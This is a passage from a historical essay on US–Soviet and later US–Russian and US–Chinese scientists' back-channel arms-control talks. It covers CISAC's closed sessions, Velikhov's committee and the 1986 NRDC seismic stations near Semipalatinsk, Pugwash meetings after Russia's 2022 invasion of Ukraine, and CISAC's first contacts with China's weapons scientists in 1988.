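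The written record of the 1980 vote is unusually firm evidence of who stood behind a scientists' channel. Before the 1967 Moscow session, Doty had only heard that Kosygin approved of it. The 1980 record shows that the Soviet scientists could not choose their own delegation or decide what it would say. The American scientists were right to assume that the Soviet delegates had instructions, and they could also assume that an official would want to know how the talks had gone.

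The resolution gives no reasons, so the party's motives have to be inferred from the Academy's covering memo. The memo describes CISAC's members as wanting to work out security recommendations and pass them to their own governments without much publicity. It also reports that Thomas Malone, the NAS's foreign secretary, saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings that the Americans had broken off. Both points would have appealed to the secretaries, because quiet talks offered a channel to Washington just before Ronald Reagan took office and might help to end an embarrassing boycott.

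The memo should be read with caution because the Academy was trying to get a proposal approved. Two weeks earlier in Madrid, Handler had said that the joint meetings would resume only if Moscow treated scientists better. Malone may have been more conciliatory in private, or the Academy may have reported only the part of his message that the party would like. The secretaries apparently did not see Handler's public attack as a reason to refuse.

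The memo also seems to contradict the National Research Council's statement that the exchange went on "uninterrupted" after Sakharov's exile, because the two refer to different halves of the programme. The Academy was writing about bilateral meetings, which the Americans had broken off, while the exchange of individual visitors continued. "Uninterrupted" still overstates the continuity, since the programme had lost all its workshops, and the National Research Council elsewhere calls the episode a "partial interruption".

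### The talks, 1981–85

The National Research Council's account does not include the January meeting and starts with an exploratory meeting in June 1981. There the two groups agreed that talks were worth having and planned a closed series on technical questions. The first full session took place in January 1982, even though the Polish government had declared martial law in December and Reagan had retaliated by refusing to renew the agreements with Moscow on energy and on science and technology.

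Handler and Aleksandrov first discussed the idea of the talks before the invasion of Afghanistan, and the series was already more than eighteen months old when the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. The National Research Council explains the talks as a response to both events, but the airliner cannot have been a cause, and the invasion did not give the academies the idea. The growing danger may have made both academies more determined.

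The most detailed description of an early session comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Pessimistic on Nuclear Arms Control, Professor Says Upon Return From Moscow* (1982). Twelve Americans spent three days in Moscow that autumn. Besides Garwin, they included Paul Doty and Jack Ruina, both veterans of the 1960s talks, so CISAC could build on earlier experience. Doty said the meeting, unlike other such conferences, had no public side and was simply an attempt to get to know each other better.

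Outside the formal sessions, Doty's Soviet friends were gloomy. Brezhnev was seriously ill, and they expected little progress on nuclear weapons until the party chose his successor. This was useful to anyone in Washington planning the official negotiations in Geneva, and Soviet negotiators could hardly have said it there. But Doty told it to a student newspaper, and there is no sign that it changed American policy. He was modest about the group's role, saying that if the governments decided to reach an agreement, the scientists would have some ideas for carrying it out.

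The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists at the time, made a stronger claim about the following year. He wrote in 1989 that the talks had helped persuade Moscow to stop testing anti-satellite weapons. In *Arms Control Physics*, he reports that Garwin and others discussed a ban on such weapons in early 1983 with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy. In August the Soviet government declared a moratorium on its own tests and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that drew substantially on a model by Garwin and Kurt Gottfried, a physicist at Cornell.

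The draft treaty is better evidence of influence than the moratorium, because readers can compare its wording with the model it borrowed from. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaigning group, wrote that model, and the Soviets could have obtained it without CISAC. The moratorium required little sacrifice from Moscow, which already had a working anti-satellite weapon and stood to gain from a mutual halt because the United States was about to begin flight tests of a more advanced one. Velikhov's talks with Garwin may have suggested a good way to pursue an interest his government already had. That would still count as using the channel, though only the Soviet side did so, since Washington went ahead with its tests.

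By then Velikhov was also building up a separate committee of Soviet scientists with its own American contacts, but the academies' talks continued. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva negotiations on missiles in Europe, and the official arms talks did not resume until March 1985. The academies' groups outlasted the break, and Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist and Nobel laureate, attended their session in Moscow that June. He recorded his impressions in a four-page note, *Observations from Lederberg* (1985).

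They met again in Washington in April 1986. According to the National Academy of Sciences' summary of the session (1986), marked "privileged", the agenda combined items from both sides. Wolfgang Panofsky, who had been at Stowe in 1961, led the Americans, and Roald Sagdeev, director of the Soviet Institute of Space Research, led the Soviets.

### How the suspension ended

While the arms control talks continued, the rest of the relationship shrank. Officials in the Defense Department argued that the Soviets were using scientific contacts to acquire military technology, and Washington increasingly restricted what Soviet visitors could see or refused them visas. In 1982 an NAS panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell found that the Soviet authorities had sometimes given exchange visitors information-gathering assignments outside their fields of study. But it also found that universities and open science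 accounted for an insignificant part of the technology the Soviets were obtaining.

In 1985 the NAS council reconsidered the suspension. Frank Press, who had defended Carter's cuts before Congress, was now the academy's president. Sakharov was still in Gorky, so the council's original condition remained unmet, but after considerable argument the council decided to resume a broad programme. According to the National Research Council, the council had realised that its channels to the Soviet Academy had "atrophied" so badly that it could no longer hope to get the Academy to intervene for persecuted scientists.

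This conclusion was awkward for supporters of the boycott, because the council had stopped the meetings to help scientists like Sakharov and now believed it had lost the means of helping them. The arms control talks had kept the two academies in contact throughout, but evidently they could not replace the wider exchange, since a dozen people discussing missiles in closed sessions were poorly placed to ask about a mathematician who had lost his job.

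It is less certain that an open line would have done more for the dissidents. The academies had been in regular contact before 1980, and by Handler's own account the many letters and telegrams of protest had achieved little. After 1985 the Soviet Academy began to answer American enquiries about particular scientists, but its answers were usually discouraging. It would intervene only for people who had worked for the Academy itself, fewer than one in ten of those on the American lists. In other cases it replied that the person had once had access to state secrets and could not leave, without saying how long the restriction would last.

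Sakharov returned to Moscow in December 1986, after Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned him in Gorky. Two years later, at a press conference with the president of the NAS, the president of the Soviet Academy admitted that many scientists had been treated improperly. The National Research Council thinks this admission was probably the most important direct effect of the NAS's stand on human rights. By then the Soviet government was already letting thousands of refuseniks leave each year, and Gorbachev's change of policy probably contributed more to the admission than the boycott or the decision to end it.

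## New contacts between physicists at the low point of the 1980s

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, involved shooting missiles down from space. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In early November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders feared a real attack and apparently began loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft, as von Hippel recounts in Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (2021). Later that month Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on missiles in Europe.

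CISAC and its Soviet counterpart kept meeting throughout this period. A second group of physicists began talking in the same year, and by 1986 their contacts had led to American seismometers operating near the main Soviet nuclear test site.

### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

After Reagan's speech, a group of Soviet academicians wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence since the ABM Treaty. According to von Hippel, only the Federation of American Scientists answered directly. Von Hippel, its chairman, and Jeremy Stone, its director, replied that they wanted the treaty strengthened.

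*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) attributes the letter to the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. But it dates the federation's reply to 18 April, and Velikhov did not found the committee until May, at a large Academy conference in Moscow. The letter must therefore have come from people who later formed the committee, and Velikhov may already have known that he had an American partner when he founded it.

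Velikhov was a fusion physicist who had developed powerful lasers, and the Soviet leadership had asked him to review its own proposals for missile defence. His deputies on the committee were Roald Sagdeev; Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist who presented a popular science programme on television; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian. Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to teach younger Soviet scientists about arms control and to repeat the conversations of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that the Soviets would now try to convince Washington, through American colleagues, that missile defence was a mistake. Sagdeev later gave another reason for the committee. He said that the invasion of Afghanistan had interrupted regular contacts and that people on both sides saw that some had to continue. In both accounts, the committee was created because relations were bad.

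The federation's boycott over Sakharov's exile did not cover talks on war and peace, but the federation was still angry that Moscow had refused Stone a visa in 1980. It accepted an invitation from Velikhov on the understanding that its delegates could complain about Sakharov during the visit.

### Moscow and Tbilisi, November 1983

Four Americans landed in Moscow on 20 November: Stone, von Hippel, the physicist John Holdren and the weapons analyst John Pike. They held most of their talks in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. Stone published his frank diary of the visit as the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (1983).

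The Soviets presented a paper on space-based missile defence. They assumed three layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of the warheads that reached it, against 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each. The first layer would let through 1,000 of the 10,000 warheads, the second 100 and the third ten, which could still destroy ten cities. One layer would cost roughly $400 billion, and the Soviets estimated that countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 per cent as much. The Americans had reached similar conclusions. They were less comfortable with the Soviet inference that anyone who built such a leaky system must be planning to strike first and then use it to stop a weakened retaliation.

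The committee had limited authority. When Pike asked exactly what the Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests covered, Velikhov looked for his copy of it and then said that the question was beyond the Academy, and the Americans went home without an answer. The Americans also asked whether Sakharov could move closer to Moscow or into an Academy hospital. Anatoly Gromyko, the foreign minister's son, left the table, and Velikhov said there was a real problem of secrecy.

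Neither side ended the visit early when the Geneva talks collapsed. At a reception, Stone toasted the Soviet scientists who had talked to Americans even in the worst times, and Velikhov asked whether this wasn't the worst time.

Another subject was nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the earth. Senator Edward Kennedy was planning a forum on it in Washington, and an aide had asked Stone to find out whether Velikhov would come. Stone thought there was no hope of arranging this at such short notice, but before the Americans left Moscow, the Academy decided to send Velikhov and three colleagues, who testified on 8 December.

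Soviet and American modellers had both predicted severe cooling, but both groups took their assumptions about the smoke from the same 1982 paper, as von Hippel pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984). Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. He later concluded that the Soviet studies had done more to spread concern about nuclear winter than to explain it, partly because Soviet computers were weak.

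Within three weeks, scientists had travelled in both directions while the missile negotiators were not meeting. The new channel passed the test of contact, but the Americans did not know whether it gave them access to anyone important. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel recalls in an interview in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019).

### From the moratorium to an agreement

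In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then one of the younger members of the Politburo, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev became the Soviet leader and Velikhov one of his close advisers.

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He promised to extend the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States stopped testing too. The Reagan administration refused. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, lists its reasons: the Soviets had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, the Americans still needed to test theirs, and nobody could verify a moratorium. Some officials suggested that the Soviets were secretly carrying out small tests.

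That October, on a bus in Copenhagen after a conference in honour of Niels Bohr, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private Western group might check that the test site was inactive. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was developing a similar plan to monitor both countries' sites. Meeting a Soviet diplomat in Washington did not help, and Cochran then learned that the Soviet foreign ministry found his plan unacceptable. He was ready to give up when Stone advised him to try the Academy instead and invited him to a meeting in Virginia in March 1986. The Soviet scientists there liked his plan.

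In April von Hippel went to Moscow with a group of Western parliamentarians to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The group exchanged polite statements with Shevardnadze over tea. Von Hippel then took the parliamentarians to Velikhov, who immediately asked for good ideas, and the two physicists agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

Three groups brought proposals to the workshop. The parliamentarians could monitor a moratorium only if Washington joined it. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed permission from the Reagan administration, which was unlikely to give it. The NRDC could start at once and cover its own costs. Velikhov spent a weekend seeking approval from his government and then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, for jointly run seismic stations around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the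 American one in Nevada. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, with the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation among the first to help.

The scientists had also chosen a task small enough for a private group. They offered to record ground vibrations at known places, which did not require either government to accept a treaty or stop testing.

Velikhov urged the Americans to come back quickly, and they reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. When Gorbachev took the project to the Politburo, hardliners strongly objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activity. Afterwards he suggested to Velikhov that they drop it. "Sorry, boss, they're already there," Velikhov replied. Von Hippel heard this story from Velikhov, whom it flatters, so the exact words are doubtful. If the outline is right, however, a sponsor close to the leader could start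 the project before its opponents could stop it, which the foreign ministry would never have done.

### What the seismometers could measure

The visiting seismologists first set up portable instruments on granite. They later moved to permanent ones in holes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They chose seismometers that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, because at high frequencies an earthquake's signal fades and a small explosion's can stand out.

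Von Hippel had shown Gorbachev an example that July. In September 1979, a seismic array in Norway had recorded a strong earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. Between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, the record showed only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2, it also showed a sharp peak from a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, about 4,000 kilometres from the array. Von Hippel's accounts differ on whether this was a small nuclear test or 500 tons of chemical explosive, but either would show that higher frequencies can reveal a small explosion during an earthquake.

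Instruments close to a test site could detect much smaller explosions. In 1987 the Soviets set off 20 tons of chemical explosive to demonstrate the sensitivity of stations about 100 kilometres away, and the NRDC repeated the demonstration in Nevada the following year. Opponents of a test ban often argued that the Soviets could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavern. They claimed this would weaken the signal by a factor of 300, which von Hippel and colleagues consider exaggerated. Even at that figure, a five-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about 17 tons, roughly the size of the Soviet demonstration.

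A few stations around one site could not rule out Soviet tests elsewhere. The first recordings contained earthquakes and no nuclear tests, which was consistent with the moratorium, but the stations fell far short of a system for enforcing a treaty. The project also gathered data on how well the rock carried vibrations, which the designers of such a system would need.

The project mainly changed what people believed Moscow would accept. In 1962 Khrushchev had offered to accept three unmanned "black boxes", but now American scientists were working beside the test site. Von Hippel thought in 1989 that the project had probably made more political difference than the moratorium.

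### Washington's response

The US government was divided over the project. DeWind's contacts in the Reagan administration helped the NRDC get quick permission to export the seismometers and to place stations on federal land in Nevada. But the government did not let the Soviet seismologists work there until 1988, two years after the Americans had started in Kazakhstan.

Colonel Ed Nawrocki was unusually candid about why the Pentagon objected. He worked for Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who opposed a test ban. Nawrocki said officials had relied on verification as their main public argument because it was such a "showstopper", and the NRDC was trying to take that argument away. If the NRDC succeeded, officials would have to argue openly that the United States needed to test new weapons.

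Congress was more receptive. Democratic congressman Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also refrained. Christopher Paine, who devised the measure for Markey, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even campaigners for a test ban had thought it could not pass. Cochran says in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that several moderate Democrats changed their minds after hearing about the work in Kazakhstan.

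The Senate did not agree, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress forced an end to American tests with a law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. The seismologists had removed one of the best arguments against such a law, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then and Russia was not testing, which probably mattered more. On the American side, the project passed the test of access in 1986, when its results reached legislators within weeks. It passed the test of use only partly and after a long delay.

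### Whether the committee was a propaganda vehicle

Critics had good reason to be suspicious of the committee. In Spencer's interview *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, von Hippel said it had begun with "a big set piece" of speeches. Its first technical report attacked an American weapons programme. In Tbilisi, Stone's hosts put the talks on the radio without asking him, though they stopped when he objected. The Soviet scientists also kept suggesting that the federation find a wider American audience for their joint conclusions.

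Soviet secrecy also biased the discussions. American trade magazines described planned American weapons in detail, while the Soviet Union published nothing comparable. Von Hippel admitted in January 1984 that talks based on the published material tended to support the Soviet claim of only responding to American weapons. He still thought it wrong to dismiss the committee as propaganda, because its leaders were serious about agreements and were telling the Soviet public how terrible a nuclear war would be.

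In December 1987 Gorbachev announced that Soviet scientists could detect nuclear warheads on ships without going aboard. According to Sagdeev, Velikhov had told him this before anyone had checked it. Two months later the committee brought the Americans a paper reporting no technical basis for Gorbachev's statement. This is better evidence that the committee was not purely a propaganda body, although by 1988 contradicting the leader was much safer than in 1983. The episode also shows a danger of scientists having good access to a leader, since that access let Velikhov pass a bad idea straight to Gorbachev.

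The Americans did not deny that the Soviets were using them. Cochran says Velikhov used the visits to help Gorbachev open up secret facilities, and von Hippel knew that reformers wanted foreign support for their own proposals. He suspected the reformers liked his title because it made him sound like the chairman of all American scientists. Both men accepted the arrangement because they wanted the same things as the reformers. That is a reasonable defence of the seismic project, which produced data anyone could examine, but a weaker one of the early meetings, when the Americans did not know whom they were helping.

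### What the Soviet government used

The committee had its clearest success in influencing Soviet policy. In 1984 a group led by Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended that Moscow answer Star Wars with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own version. Gorbachev adopted this policy, and over the next few years the government phased out most of its comparable programmes. The contacts with American scientists played some part, because Garwin had helped the Soviet scientists understand the weaknesses of the American proposals. But Sagdeev had already told the Americans on their first full day in Moscow in 1983 that his country could not afford such defences and would find its own approach, so the Soviet scientists probably needed their American colleagues more for supporting evidence than for the idea.

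Gorbachev was still refusing deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan limited Star Wars. In February 1987 Stone and von Hippel visited Sakharov, who had just returned to Moscow, and Stone argued that the Soviets should ignore the programme and accept the cuts. Sakharov said he planned to recommend the same thing at a scientists' forum a few days later. When he did, Velikhov and Kokoshin argued at length against some of his ideas, Sakharov recalled in Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*. Gorbachev nevertheless dropped the condition soon afterwards. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had also sent him a memo that month urging this, and it is impossible to say whose advice mattered most.

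Stone's argument still reached Gorbachev, because the KGB had bugged Sakharov's flat. The KGB's chief sent Gorbachev a transcript of the conversation, which scholars found after the Soviet collapse. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, had underlined parts of it, mostly facts about the balance of forces.

The channel depended heavily on a few people. By late 1989 Velikhov had joined the party's Central Committee and was running a large nuclear institute, while Sagdeev was campaigning for political reform. Von Hippel was unsure what would become of their committee. Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* (2009) that the opening of Soviet politics after 1989 left such scientists freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted.

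## Western and Russian scientists after the invasion of Ukraine

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western and Russian scientists worked together on a far larger scale than the Cold War academies ever had. By early 2022 about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia were working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

On 24 February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Within three years, Western governments and laboratories had ended much of their joint research with Russia. The private talks on nuclear weapons involved far fewer people and recovered better, though it is unclear what any government gained from them.

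### The end of joint research

The day after the invasion, Germany's main research organisations recommended an immediate freeze on cooperation with Russian state institutions. On 3 March, scientists at CERN and at DESY, a particle physics laboratory in Hamburg, sent DESY's directors an open letter protesting the laboratory's strict treatment of its Russian and Belarusian partners. The European Commission stopped funding Russian research, as Krasnyak and Ruffini describe. In the Arctic, governments and institutes suspended hundreds of projects, many of them scientific, according to Williams and Marquant (2025). Cooperation in the Antarctic continued, and speakers at a meeting summarised in UArctic's *The Bear in the Room* (2024) could not agree on why.

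The White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022), issued that June, required federal agencies to wind down research with institutes tied to the Russian government. Projects begun before the invasion could finish, but agencies would start no new ones in the affected fields. Unlike Carter's cuts in 1980, this policy would leave very little joint research once the old projects ended.

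Private institutions such as Pugwash and the NAS could decide for themselves whether to work with Russia. But organisations that did so on government grants or contracts had to consult the agency paying them, and the NAS does much of its work on government contracts.

CERN cut ties more slowly. Its council, on which the member governments sit, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and ruled out new collaborations (CERN, 2022). In December 2023 the council decided not to renew its five-year agreement with Russia, and relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). According to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), formal cooperation began in 1967, so it had survived the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

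CERN's break with Russia applied to institutes, so Russians employed elsewhere could stay. CERN staff spent two and a half years helping others find new employers. Some had signed statements against their government and could not safely go home. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year.

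CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member states. Existing projects could continue, but only with the people already working on them. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, objected that Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. Vladimir Putin had also held a meeting on defence and security there in June 2024. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, thought the link was worth keeping as a channel of communication.

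Gerson Sher, who had spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, told Physics Today that the West should boycott JINR if Putin was asking its scientists to help the war effort. He said the Cold War was no guide because "It's a hot war," but he expected cooperation to resume after the war.

Jung's argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who analyse particle collisions together have little reason to discuss a ceasefire. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist from Dubna, gave a better reason for keeping the link when he warned that young Russians who could not work at CERN might turn to China or to military research.

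### What Russian scientists could say

An open letter from Russian scientists opposing the war, published on the day of the invasion, gathered more than 4,000 signatures within hours and over 10,000 by early May, according to Social Science Space (2022). The signatories blamed the war entirely on Russia, and about 25 of them were members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, MyJoyOnline reported. The Royal Society's *Joint statement by the national academies of the G7 states* (2022) condemned the invasion but acknowledged the Russian scientists who were ashamed of it.

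On 4 March Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, and the Russian Union of Rectors, which represents university heads, publicly supported the invasion. The Russian Academy's leadership was more cautious. The Russian Pugwash Committee's *Statement by members of the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences* (2022) called for a ceasefire and negotiations but attributed the "acute military conflict" to many years of confrontation in Ukraine.

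Russian scientists who publicly supported the war could lose Western contacts. The White House advised agencies to curtail dealings with people who had expressed such support. The EPH Conference, a European public health meeting, accepted Russian speakers but reserved the right to turn away open supporters of the invasion. Scientists who publicly opposed the war could be prosecuted at home. The Russians best able to keep attending meetings were therefore probably those who had said little, many of them at state institutes. Western colleagues could expect them to know the official position but could not easily tell whether they agreed with it, which had also been the difficulty with Soviet delegates.

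Even routine professional contact with foreigners had become dangerous for Russian scientists. In 2022 and 2023 the security service arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. In 2024 courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years and Alexander Shiplyuk to 15 for treason. Colleagues of the three protested that the men had only published papers and given talks abroad, and that the institute had checked the material for secrets. In 2023 Russia raised the maximum sentence for treason to life. Another law, in force since December 2022, lets the state label anyone it considers to be under foreign influence a "foreign agent". Russians who want to discuss missiles with Americans are now much safer doing so at meetings the state has approved.

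Travel was difficult too. Western countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines, Russia closed its own in return, and Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad. Turkey and Serbia kept direct flights from Moscow and admitted Russians without visas, which probably explains why Pugwash held so many of its next meetings in Istanbul and Belgrade.

### How Pugwash resumed its meetings

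Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Pugwash (2022) declared that the invasion "should be reversed". The Canadian Pugwash Group demanded that Russia withdraw all its forces from Ukraine. The Russian Pugwash Committee, which is under the presidium of the Russian Academy, according to Scientific Russia, posted the international Pugwash statement on its blog on 28 February, a week before doing so would have been much riskier.

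Meetings took longer to arrange. Pugwash's public list of its work on Russia includes notes and declarations for the rest of 2022, but no meeting with Russian experts until an online roundtable on 4 May 2023, more than fourteen months after the invasion. At a second roundtable on 1 June, 15 experts and former officials discussed how to restart official talks. Pugwash's *Istanbul workshop on Strategic Arms Control* (2024) records an in-person meeting of 17 American, Russian, Chinese and European experts in April 2024. In 1968, by contrast, Pugwash's annual conference opened three weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

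The apparent silence may partly reflect gaps in the record. Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, Pugwash's secretary general until 2024, constantly telephoned, texted and emailed his contacts, but two Pugwash insiders, Christiansen and Simonen (2025), say in *Dialogue Across Divides* that they had access to almost none of those messages. They also warn that meeting reports leave out much of what matters, including how the organisers persuaded particular people to come.

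Russians attended another Istanbul workshop in May 2024 and a meeting in Vienna that September, according to the annual report of the German Pugwash representative, *Jahresbericht 2024 des Pugwash-Beauftragten der VDW* (Neuneck, 2025). Pugwash reported twenty participants at each of two later workshops, in Belgrade that October and in Istanbul in January 2025, but did not give their nationalities. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation, paid for the January workshop.

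In November 2025 Pugwash held a full conference in Hiroshima, its first since 2017, a gap that began well before the war. The programme (Pugwash, 2025) lists at least three Russians among the speakers. It also lists Sergey Oznobishchev, of a Russian Academy of Sciences institute, on a closed panel with Pavlo Klimkin, Ukraine's foreign minister from 2014 to 2019. The programme doesn't prove that both men attended, but Pugwash evidently thought they could appear together.

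The working group on European security disagreed about who was responsible for drone flights over Europe. It also discussed a halt to attacks on energy infrastructure, prisoner exchanges, and Black Sea trade routes. *Report of Working Group 5* (Alic and Street, 2025) attributes no remarks to named participants because the group met under the Chatham House Rule, so it does not show whether the Russians and Ukrainians present agreed on anything.

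The council's closing statement (Pugwash, 2025) was milder than the declaration of February 2022. It condemned nuclear coercion in the war without naming Russia and did not ask Russia to withdraw. Sergey Batsanov, a retired Russian ambassador, sits on the council, so the council may have needed softer wording to reach agreement. But Washington was by then promoting a freeze along the front line, and the council may have thought another call for withdrawal was pointless.

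### The academies

The American and Russian academies signed a five-year cooperation agreement in March 2019, according to the National Academies' *Russian and U.S. Academies Sign Agreement to Continue Cooperation* (2019). It should have expired in March 2024, and neither side seems to have announced a renewal.

CISAC's talks with the Russians are harder to trace. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists them as in progress, with topics including missile defence, space security and cyber security, but the page is undated. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, reported "regular" meetings in March and May 2023 between the Russian Academy's institute for American studies and a partner it calls CISAC. That could be the National Academies' committee or a Stanford University centre with the same initials.

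The Russian side was well connected. RIAC's *The Impact of Missile Defense Systems Development on Strategic Stability* (2023) names Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's nuclear missile forces, among those at the May meeting. Alexei Gromyko, whose father had been at the Tbilisi talks in 1983, also attended.

Rita Guenther, who runs such talks for the National Academies, discussed them in February 2026 at the Stimson Center's online event *The Expiration of New Start*. She said the academies had learned from working with their Russian counterparts to stay engaged through difficult times. In her account, participants could learn what the other side feared and explain the thinking in their own capital. She gave no dates or examples, and she stressed that some subjects need quiet discussion. Her remarks are good evidence that the academies still value the channel, but they do not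 establish how often the two sides meet.

Other American bodies kept up contact. Russia Matters' *Scenarios for the Future of US-Russia Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (2025) summarises a RAND project in which American and Russian experts worked out how relations might develop over five to ten years. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which once ran SADS, now brings together American, Russian and Chinese experts.

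In 2026 the NAS also invited the Russian Academy to join Science20, a forum for the academies of the G20 countries. A Russian diplomat quoted in TASS's *US invites Russian Academy of Sciences to join Science20* (2026) added that Russian scientists were also invited to a June meeting in Washington on natural disasters. The invitations were a step towards restoring ordinary scientific contact, but a modest one, because Russia belongs to the G20 and the NAS was that year's host.

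### New START and access to officials

In October 2022 American officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, spoke by telephone twice in three days. In November the director of the CIA, William Burns, met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Ankara and warned him of the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Pugwash published a note on the war on 15 October, but no scientist is known to have carried a message between the governments. Officials had little need of scientists as intermediaries because they could speak to each other directly.

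Pugwash's access had improved by 2025, at least in Moscow. That October its new secretary general, the Argentine physicist Karen Hallberg, and its president, Hussain Al-Shahristani, met Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, according to Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025). They also met the president of the Russian Academy. There is no comparable evidence of access in Washington, although Kennedy's science adviser had once been a Pugwash regular. The American speakers in Hiroshima included academics and Thomas Countryman, who had left the State Department in 2017.

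About two weeks before Ryabkov's visitors arrived, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the limits of New START for a year after it expired on 5 February 2026. New START was the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and it allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads. President Trump reacted warmly in public, but the US government had still not officially answered two days before the treaty expired, when Guenther and five other experts discussed it at the Stimson event.

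Guenther and Matthew Bunn, of Harvard, both wanted the United States to accept Putin's offer. Bunn argued that a pause would do it little harm, because any build-up would take time to prepare. Feodor Voitolovsky, who directs a Russian Academy institute, said Moscow had refused to discuss nuclear stability in 2022 and 2023 but would now do so before the war ended. An American official might have found this useful, though Voitolovsky said it in public. When the host asked how long the offer would stand, Voitolovsky called himself "just an irresponsible academic" and referred the question to Putin.

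The treaty expired. On 13 March Hallberg told a conference in Moscow that both governments should build on Putin's proposal (Pugwash, 2026). Because the proposal came from the Kremlin, the scientists could have claimed little credit even if Washington had accepted it. No government is known to have acted on anything that Pugwash or the academies passed on during the war. The private talks may have had effects that are still secret, just as the party Secretariat's vote on the CISAC talks was secret in 1980.

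## American and Chinese experts through earlier crises, 1989–2024

Since 1989 the United States and China have broken off some contacts about a dozen times, over events including the Tiananmen massacre and the 2023 Chinese balloon incident. Several of the breaks were over Taiwan. Governments caused most of them, but in 1989 American scientists were among the first to withdraw, leaving a dialogue on nuclear weapons that had barely begun.

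### How CISAC reached China's bomb designers

In May 1988 Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired CISAC, went to Beijing to advise on a particle collider. He also wanted to find out whether Chinese scientists would discuss arms control, as the Soviets did. In his diary he called the list of people planning to attend the meeting "somewhat frightening". About 30 people came, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, according to the historian Wang in *Controlled Exchanges* (2019).

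Panofsky needed the agreement of Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the nuclear weapons programme, who had stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University who had gone to America with Zhu as a student in 1946, brought the two men together over lunch the next day. Zhu promised to do his best, and then obtained clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

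CISAC held its first formal session in Beijing on 7 and 8 October. The six Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested what they should ask and say next. In private they told the Americans that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. The Americans had good access too. The US embassy had never heard of a "quota" test ban, which would allow each nuclear power a limited number of tests, until Panofsky told the ambassador in May that the Chinese were interested in one.

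### Tiananmen, 1989

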